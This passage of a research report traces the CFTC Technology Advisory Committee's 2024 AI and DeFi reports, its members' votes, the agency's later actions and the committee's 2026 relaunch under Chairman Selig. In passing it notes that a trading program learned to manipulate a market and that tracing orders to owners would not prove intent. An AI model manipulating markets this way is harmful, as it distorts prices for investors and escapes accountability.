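Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings, who led the emerging technologies subcommittee with Todd Smith of the National Futures Association, said there was little data on AI in the CFTC's markets when the work began, and that most existing research concerned consumers. The members came from different fields and often used the same words to mean different things, so they wrote a glossary. Some had not known about NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Todd Conklin of the Treasury said much of the work was under way when he arrived.

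Smith said they started from well-known risks, such as poor data, decisions that nobody can explain, and many firms' dependence on a few companies' models. They then made a partial list of uses, from trading and customer service to compliance and back-office work. Finally, they looked at the CFTC's existing rules for brokers, swap dealers and exchanges, and found that these already covered some of the risks.

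The subcommittee considered a more intensive risk management programme on top of those rules but saw several difficulties, including where to place human supervisors and how to deal with outside suppliers. It preferred to start with governance inside each firm, meaning clear responsibility for AI systems and a process for finding and managing their risks.

In January, Goldsmith Romero had asked the subcommittee whether the CFTC should impose standards such as NIST's. The subcommittee answered by recommending only that the agency "consider" a framework for the sector that followed NIST's guidelines. In announcing the report, the CFTC (2024) described a binding rule as a potential outcome and added that the committee did not want new AI risks written into the existing requirements, at least initially. The cautious answer is some evidence that the subcommittee made up its own mind, even though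 Goldsmith Romero's office had played the main part in choosing its members and CFTC staff had helped with the report.

None of the five recommendations asks Congress for the new powers against AI-driven manipulation that Goldsmith Romero had also raised in January.

The committee recommended that the CFTC hold a public roundtable and ask registered firms how they use AI, consider a risk management framework based on NIST's, and list its existing rules that bear on AI and look for gaps. It also recommended that the agency align its AI policies with those of other agencies and send staff to discussions of AI at home and abroad, with extra money for technical expertise where possible. Turner Lee said that this committee had given the work to the agency's staff, while many federal panels she had served on left it to Congress.

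### Cutinho's objection

After Smith moved to adopt the AI report and several members seconded the motion, Cutinho said he was not comfortable voting for the report. He found it confusing because it did not separate AI as a discipline from generative AI, which is one product of that discipline. He also expected AI to become part of every business, and firms already had bodies and frameworks for managing risk. He thought treating AI as something distinct, or creating "yet another governance body" for it, would therefore cause risks and conflicts.

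Turner Lee answered that "every report is not for everybody". She said the drafters had struggled with how technical to be in a fast-changing field, and that the proposed roundtable would leave room for more work. House shared some of Cutinho's doubts about regulating a general-purpose technology, but she understood the recommendation as a proposal to adapt NIST's framework to the CFTC's sector, much as NIST writes guidelines for particular industries. Smith added that the report used existing risk management rules where it could.

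Jonah Crane of Klaros Group said he struggled with the same question as Cutinho. Financial firms had spent years trying to apply their existing frameworks to AI and had found it harder than it sounds. He read the report as offering ways to fit AI into those frameworks. Justin Slaughter of the crypto investor Paradigm thought truly technology-neutral regulation was "something of a fantasy", because new technology changes what the rules have to do. He considered the report a reasonable middle ground and reminded Cutinho that it was not binding.

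Cutinho was partly right, because all five recommendations concern AI in general, although the glossary had separate entries for AI and generative AI and the findings discussed some of their risks separately. An exchange that has used trading algorithms for decades could reasonably ask whether those algorithms need the same governance as a chatbot. His worry about new governance bodies is harder to support, since none of the recommendations calls for one. A future rule based on NIST's framework could still create separate duties for AI, which he wanted to avoid.

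He had also had less chance than others to raise these points earlier, because no exchange company had a seat on the emerging technologies subcommittee. In January, by contrast, he had voted for a report he had helped write.

### The two roll calls

The CFTC's January and May transcripts record how each member voted, so readers can compare the drafters' votes on each report with everyone else's. This section counts as drafters of the DeFi report the people on the CFTC's July 2023 subcommittee roster. For the AI report, it counts the eleven people Goldsmith Romero named in her opening remarks, plus House, whom she added later in the meeting.

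| Report and group | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFi: drafting subcommittee | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| DeFi: other members | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **DeFi: total** | **14** | **0** | **5** |
| AI: drafting subcommittee | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| AI: other members | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| **AI: total** | **19** | **0** | **1** |

Twelve drafters voted for the DeFi report: House, Awrey, Crane, Cutinho, Slaughter, Ari Redbord, Nikos Andrikogiannopoulos, Christian Catalini, Michael Shaulov, Emin Gün Sirer, Corey Then and Jeffery Zhang. Guido and Michael Greenwald of Amazon Web Services abstained. Among the other members, Smith and Tim Gallagher voted yes, and Turner Lee, Saluzzi and Suppan abstained.

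It is unclear whether Greenwald counts as a drafter. He was on the July roster, but the report does not list him as a subcommittee member. If he counts as an outsider, the drafters split 12 to 1 and the others 2 to 4. Either way, most drafters voted for the report and most of the others did not, but there were so few outsiders that one person can noticeably change the proportions.

The AI vote did not follow this pattern, since nine of the ten outsiders voted yes and only Cutinho abstained. DeFi may have divided the members more than AI did, or it may have been easy to agree on a report that mostly advised the CFTC to find out more. The voters also changed between the two meetings. Of the January abstainers, only Turner Lee and Suppan voted in May, and both approved a report they had helped write.

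None of the five members who abstained gave a reason at the roll call. Guido had just called the DeFi report one of the better ones he had seen, "if not the best", and Turner Lee had called it a model for future reports. Saluzzi had described himself as a novice in the field, and Suppan had said he worked on CFTC rules, not DeFi. They may have abstained because they disagreed or because they did not feel qualified to judge.

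By the classification used earlier for the membership, people from crypto firms cast seven of the 14 votes for the DeFi report. Nobody from a public interest group or think tank voted for it. Turner Lee and Suppan abstained. Cantrell Dumas of Better Markets, who held the only public interest seat on the drafting subcommittee, attended the meeting, but his name is not in the roll call. All three voted for the AI report, which they had helped to draft.

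The DeFi report received 14 votes in favor and would have passed even if the five abstainers had voted no. Those 14 votes came from less than half of a committee of about 30. Besides Dumas, four members who attended have no recorded vote, because two had left the call and two did not answer when their names were called.

### Why the transcripts matter

The official vote totals do not reflect the strongest criticism of the DeFi report, because Allen was not there to vote against it. The CFTC's January minutes record only that she "provided a statement on the report", so a reader could take her for a supporter, and they omit House's reply. They also wrongly credit House with the motion to adopt the report, which came from Then, an executive at the crypto company Circle. FIA's *CFTC Technology Advisory Committee discusses AI*, the futures industry's own account, includes the vote but not the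 dissent.

The CFTC's May minutes have similar gaps. They include Cutinho's complaint about generative AI but omit his point about governance and all five replies. House signed them on 26 November, almost seven months after the meeting. However, they are easier to use than the transcript for checking the result of the vote, because Anthony Biagioli, the designated federal officer, first announced 18 yes votes and corrected the number to 19 only as he closed the meeting.

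The DeFi report also does not list Allen's dissent in its table of contents. A note at the front refers readers to the CFTC's website for members' individual statements. It attributes the report's views to the subcommittee and not necessarily to the full committee, although the full committee had adopted the report.

### No report on cybersecurity

The cybersecurity subcommittee published no report during the period of the four meetings, and the committee never voted on one. In January, Goldsmith Romero had suggested that the subcommittee consider the federal government's "zero trust" strategy, under which a system verifies every user and device instead of trusting those already inside its network. In May, Gallagher, who led the subcommittee with Guido, praised the AI report and hoped his own group would build on it. When Goldsmith Romero closed the May meeting, she congratulated the members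 on the DeFi and AI reports.

Neither of them explained why there was no report. Overlapping membership may have contributed, since Guido was also on both of the other subcommittees. A separate report may also have seemed less urgent because the CFTC had proposed its own rule on cyber resilience in December 2023, after a year of work led by Goldsmith Romero.

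## What the CFTC did with the advice

The CFTC was not required to reply formally to the two reports, so evidence of its response has to come from later staff papers, speeches and events. The clearest evidence is a December 2024 staff advisory, which cites the committee's AI report in a footnote. Other agency steps match parts of the advice, but several came before it and the rest have no documented link to it.

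### Work that came before the AI report

In *How the CFTC is overseeing AI risks*, Powell (2024) dated the agency's first formal steps to October 2019, when it published a primer on AI in financial markets. In November 2023 Chairman Rostin Behnam announced a staff task force on AI. On 25 January 2024 staff asked the public to comment on AI in the markets the CFTC regulates, and the agency warned customers about AI trading scams. On 1 May it named Ted Kaouk as its first chief AI officer. According to the CFTC transcript, Goldsmith Romero introduced him the next day at the meeting where the committee adopted the AI report.

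The report therefore caused none of these steps. The committee's earlier meetings may have helped, because members had discussed AI in public since March 2023, and the request for comment came 17 days after Wellman's talk on manipulation. But the task force already existed by then, and Powell's timeline does not link the request to the committee.

### The inventory of existing rules

The CFTC's December 2024 advisory (CFTC, 2024) supplied part of the list of existing rules the committee had asked for. Four CFTC divisions wrote it to remind firms of their existing duties and cited the committee's report as one of several sources. The others included the public comments, conversations with firms and regulators, White House guidance and the work of the Market Risk Advisory Committee, another CFTC panel.

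Staff went through the main types of firm and matched likely uses of AI to existing requirements:

- An exchange might use AI to predict incoming orders and prepare its computers for them, but it must still run an open and competitive market.
- A clearing house that buys an AI system from a supplier remains responsible for it, and must tell the CFTC in advance about material changes to its automated systems.
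- A fund operator might use generative AI to update a disclosure document, but the usual disclosure rules still apply.
- A futures broker might use AI to keep track of customers' money, which it must still hold separately from its own.

Staff called the list "neither exhaustive nor definitive". They did not identify any rule that failed to cover AI, so the advisory lacks the gap analysis the committee also wanted. They discussed AI as a tool for catching abusive trading, but not the possibility that a trading program might learn to manipulate a market, as Wellman's had. The advisory created no new obligations and represented only the views of the four divisions. Staff said they might later revise it or recommend new regulations.

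The footnote shows that staff had reviewed the committee's report, but how much it influenced them is harder to determine. *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory* (Behnam, 2024) describes the advisory as the product of months of work by the chairman's task force, also informed by public comments. One comment came from FIA, CME Group and the exchange operator ICE, which, Powell reported, wanted the CFTC to stay neutral about technology and look at particular uses of AI. The advisory addressed AI use by use and added no rules, so it suited the industry as well as the committee. FIA had also asked the agency not to define AI, but staff did, using the definition from President Biden's executive order.

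### The risk framework, other agencies and staff expertise

The CFTC is not known to have proposed an AI risk management framework based on NIST's guidance. Staff did not mention NIST in the advisory, but they expected exchanges and clearing houses to follow "generally accepted standards" and best practices for AI systems, so a firm could use NIST's framework but would not have to. The committee had only asked the CFTC to "consider" a framework, so officials could have considered one privately and decided against it.

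There is also little evidence on whether the CFTC aligned its AI policy with other agencies. Staff consulted other US financial regulators before writing the advisory and cited a June 2024 Treasury request for information on AI, but there is no sign of the process for aligning AI policy that the committee had wanted. The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) worked together in 2026, but on other subjects. Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026) mentions joint orders on the collateral that customers must post and a joint request for comment on the definitions of derivatives.

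Kaouk's appointment fits the committee's recommendation on staff expertise, but it came a day before the recommendation and so was not a response to it. He later signed the advisory as head of the Division of Data. By October 2026 the agency was building its own AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. That suggests the agency has some technical capacity, but no budget increase resulting from the committee's advice has come to light.

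### A roundtable after two and a half years

The closest match to the proposed public roundtable took place on 28 October 2026, almost 30 months after the committee's recommendation. The CFTC (2026) announced it in September as the first in a series called the Frontier Forum, and did not mention the committee. The agency's Innovation Task Force organised the event. The CFTC had set up the task force in March to work on AI, crypto and prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcome of events such as elections.

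EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) describes an agenda of two sessions, one on how AI might change derivatives markets and one on agents, programs that carry out financial transactions for their users. The speakers came from a fund industry association, technology and crypto companies and an advocacy group. EconoTimes names no large exchange, bank or futures broker among them. The committee had wanted to learn which kinds of AI registered firms used and for what, and to discuss human oversight, training data and good practice. These speakers could cover some of that, but the forum was poorly suited to finding out what the largest registered firms were doing.

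CFTC Chairman Michael Selig asked at the forum who is accountable when software trades for a user, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reported that he promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views. The spread of trading agents is a likelier reason for the forum than a 2024 recommendation, especially since the agency's leadership had changed completely in between.

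### How outsiders judged the response

In May 2024, Powell expected the CFTC to move more slowly than the SEC and the consumer finance regulator, gathering information and reviewing its rules before proposing anything. That was roughly what the committee had advised and what the agency did for the rest of the year. Powell also pointed out that firms could not wait for new rules, because the CFTC could argue that existing risk management requirements already covered AI.

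Consumer groups wanted more. Public Citizen warned that automated systems without human control could cause severe volatility, citing the May 2010 crash, when the Dow Jones index fell 600 points and recovered within 20 minutes. Better Markets, which had a seat on the committee, warned of manipulation and distorted commodity prices. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed any definition of AI because a broad one would cover low-risk technology and a narrow one would soon be out of date.

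Law firms treated the CFTC's 2024 work on AI as a beginning. K&L Gates titled its piece on the advisory *CFTC Staff Takes a Measured First Step in Artificial Intelligence*. Greenberg Traurig's *Reviewing 2024 CFTC AI Initiatives and Looking Ahead* lists the committee's report alongside the request for comment, Kaouk's appointment and the advisory, and mentions possible new regulations in 2025. Both pieces mostly assess the CFTC's approach to AI and give little evidence about how much the committee influenced it.

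### What followed the DeFi report

The only later step that bears closely on the DeFi report came in August 2026, when Selig told staff to talk to developers of on-chain finance protocols, the programs that make up DeFi, and find ways for them to operate legally in the United States. The digital assets subcommittee had also wanted policymakers to work with these developers, but while studying the risks and the existing rules, whereas Selig began with the aim of letting them into the country. The day before Selig's instruction, according to Cooley, President Trump had said that the CFTC was working to bring Hyperliquid, a prominent offshore crypto derivatives exchange, into the United States.

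Neither Cooley nor FIA's *From perpetuals to compute futures* (2026) connects Selig's instruction to the 2024 report. Both describe the instruction alongside his plan to write crypto rules under the CFTC's existing powers if Congress failed to pass the CLARITY Act, a bill on regulating digital assets. FIA stressed that he had told staff to explore rules and had not announced a new regime. Research for this report found no CFTC project on digital identity or anti-money-laundering checks for DeFi, the subcommittee's most urgent request.

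### How Goldsmith Romero's committee ended

The committee held no further meetings in 2024. Its CFTC web page, as of March 2025, lists none after AI Day. The agency nevertheless renewed the committee's charter for two years in August 2024. In the new charter, the CFTC estimated that the committee would need $170,787 a year and 0.46 of one employee's time, both somewhat less than in 2022.

Goldsmith Romero announced in February 2025 that she would leave the agency. She had planned to go once the Senate confirmed Brian Quintenz, the committee's former sponsor, as chairman. Bloomberg Law's *CFTC to Dwindle to Two Members After Goldsmith Romero Departure* (2025) reported that she set a date before his hearing was scheduled. Her last day was 31 May. She praised the members for "landmark reports" and public forums in her farewell statement, *CFTC Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero Announces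 Departure From CFTC* (2025), but did not name any CFTC action that resulted from the reports or forums.

It is unclear who sponsored the committee for the next seven months. In January 2026 Selig renamed it the Innovation Advisory Committee and became its sponsor, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Chairman Selig Launches The CFTC Innovation Advisory Committee* (2026). The CFTC's *Amended Charter of the Innovation Advisory Committee* (2026) kept the committee's duties, budget and requirement for a balance of viewpoints.

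### The new members

In practice Selig replaced all of Goldsmith Romero's members, though CME, ICE, Cboe and Paradigm were again represented among the 35 people listed in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Announces Innovation Advisory Committee Members* (2026). Scott O'Malia, who as a commissioner in 2010 had pushed to revive the TAC, is on the new committee as head of ISDA, the swaps industry's trade association. The table sorts the new members by employer, using the same rule as the 2023 list, with an extra row for prediction markets and betting companies.

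| Employer | March 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto firms | 11 | 17 |
| Exchanges and clearing houses | 3 | 7 |
| Prediction markets and betting companies | 0 | 5 |
| Other companies and trade associations | 7 | 4 |
| Academia | 3 | 2 |
| Public interest groups and think tanks | 4 | 0 |
| Government and regulators | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **31** | **35** |

Companies and their trade associations held 33 of the 35 seats, or 94%, up from 68% in 2023. The crypto total is one higher than Schiffrin's and depends on how one classifies firms such as Bitnomial, a crypto derivatives exchange. Selig had said he would add academics and public interest representatives to an initial group of chief executives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto, Prediction Market Chiefs Gain Sway as CFTC Advisers* (2026). He appointed academics but no public interest representatives. Nobody on the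 February list came from a company that mainly develops AI.

J. Christopher Giancarlo, a former CFTC chairman, told Bloomberg Government that Selig could now draw on the expertise of leading chief executives. Timothy Massad, another former chairman, said an advisory committee's role "depends on what the chairman wants out of it". It can help develop policy, he said, or just give the appearance of consulting the market. Goldsmith Romero had been one of five commissioners and had to hope the others would act on her committee's reports. When Selig launched his committee, the other four seats were vacant, so only he could act on its advice.

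### The new agenda

The renamed committee first met on 20 August 2026, more than 27 months after AI Day. The CFTC's *Innovation Advisory Committee* (2026) notice allotted three hours to crypto assets, AI and prediction markets, whereas the subjects in March 2023 had been DeFi, cybersecurity and AI. Walt Lukken, the head of FIA, chaired the discussion. According to both Cooley and FIA, prediction markets caused the sharpest disagreement. Terry Duffy of CME warned that event contracts open to manipulation could damage confidence in all derivatives, and a founder of the prediction market Kalshi replied that every market has risks.

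On AI, participants urged the CFTC to regulate conduct instead of particular models or tools. One cited the agency's abandoned plan to gain access to trading firms' source code as a mistake to avoid, and proposed that every order be traceable to a responsible person or company. That would help the CFTC find out whose program had distorted a price, but it would not close the loophole Wellman described, because identifying a program's owner would not prove that the owner intended the manipulation.

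Participants also discussed AI in cybersecurity, and some opposed limits on access to the most advanced models because security researchers need them to find flaws before attackers do. Neither account mentions bias, explainability or NIST's framework, which had been central to the 2024 report. On AI, Selig highlighted a request for comment on derivatives based on the price of computing power, which AI developers could use to protect themselves against rising costs.

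Shortly before the meeting, the CFTC had renewed the committee for another two years. Learn Laws' *CFTC Renews Innovation Advisory Committee to Navigate Evolving Digital Financial Markets* (2026) puts the new cost estimate at $83,581.88 a year, about half the previous figure. It also lists the committee's accomplishments, including five recommendations on AI and six on DeFi from the 2024 financial year. The committee approved these recommendations, but no count has been found of how many the CFTC accepted.
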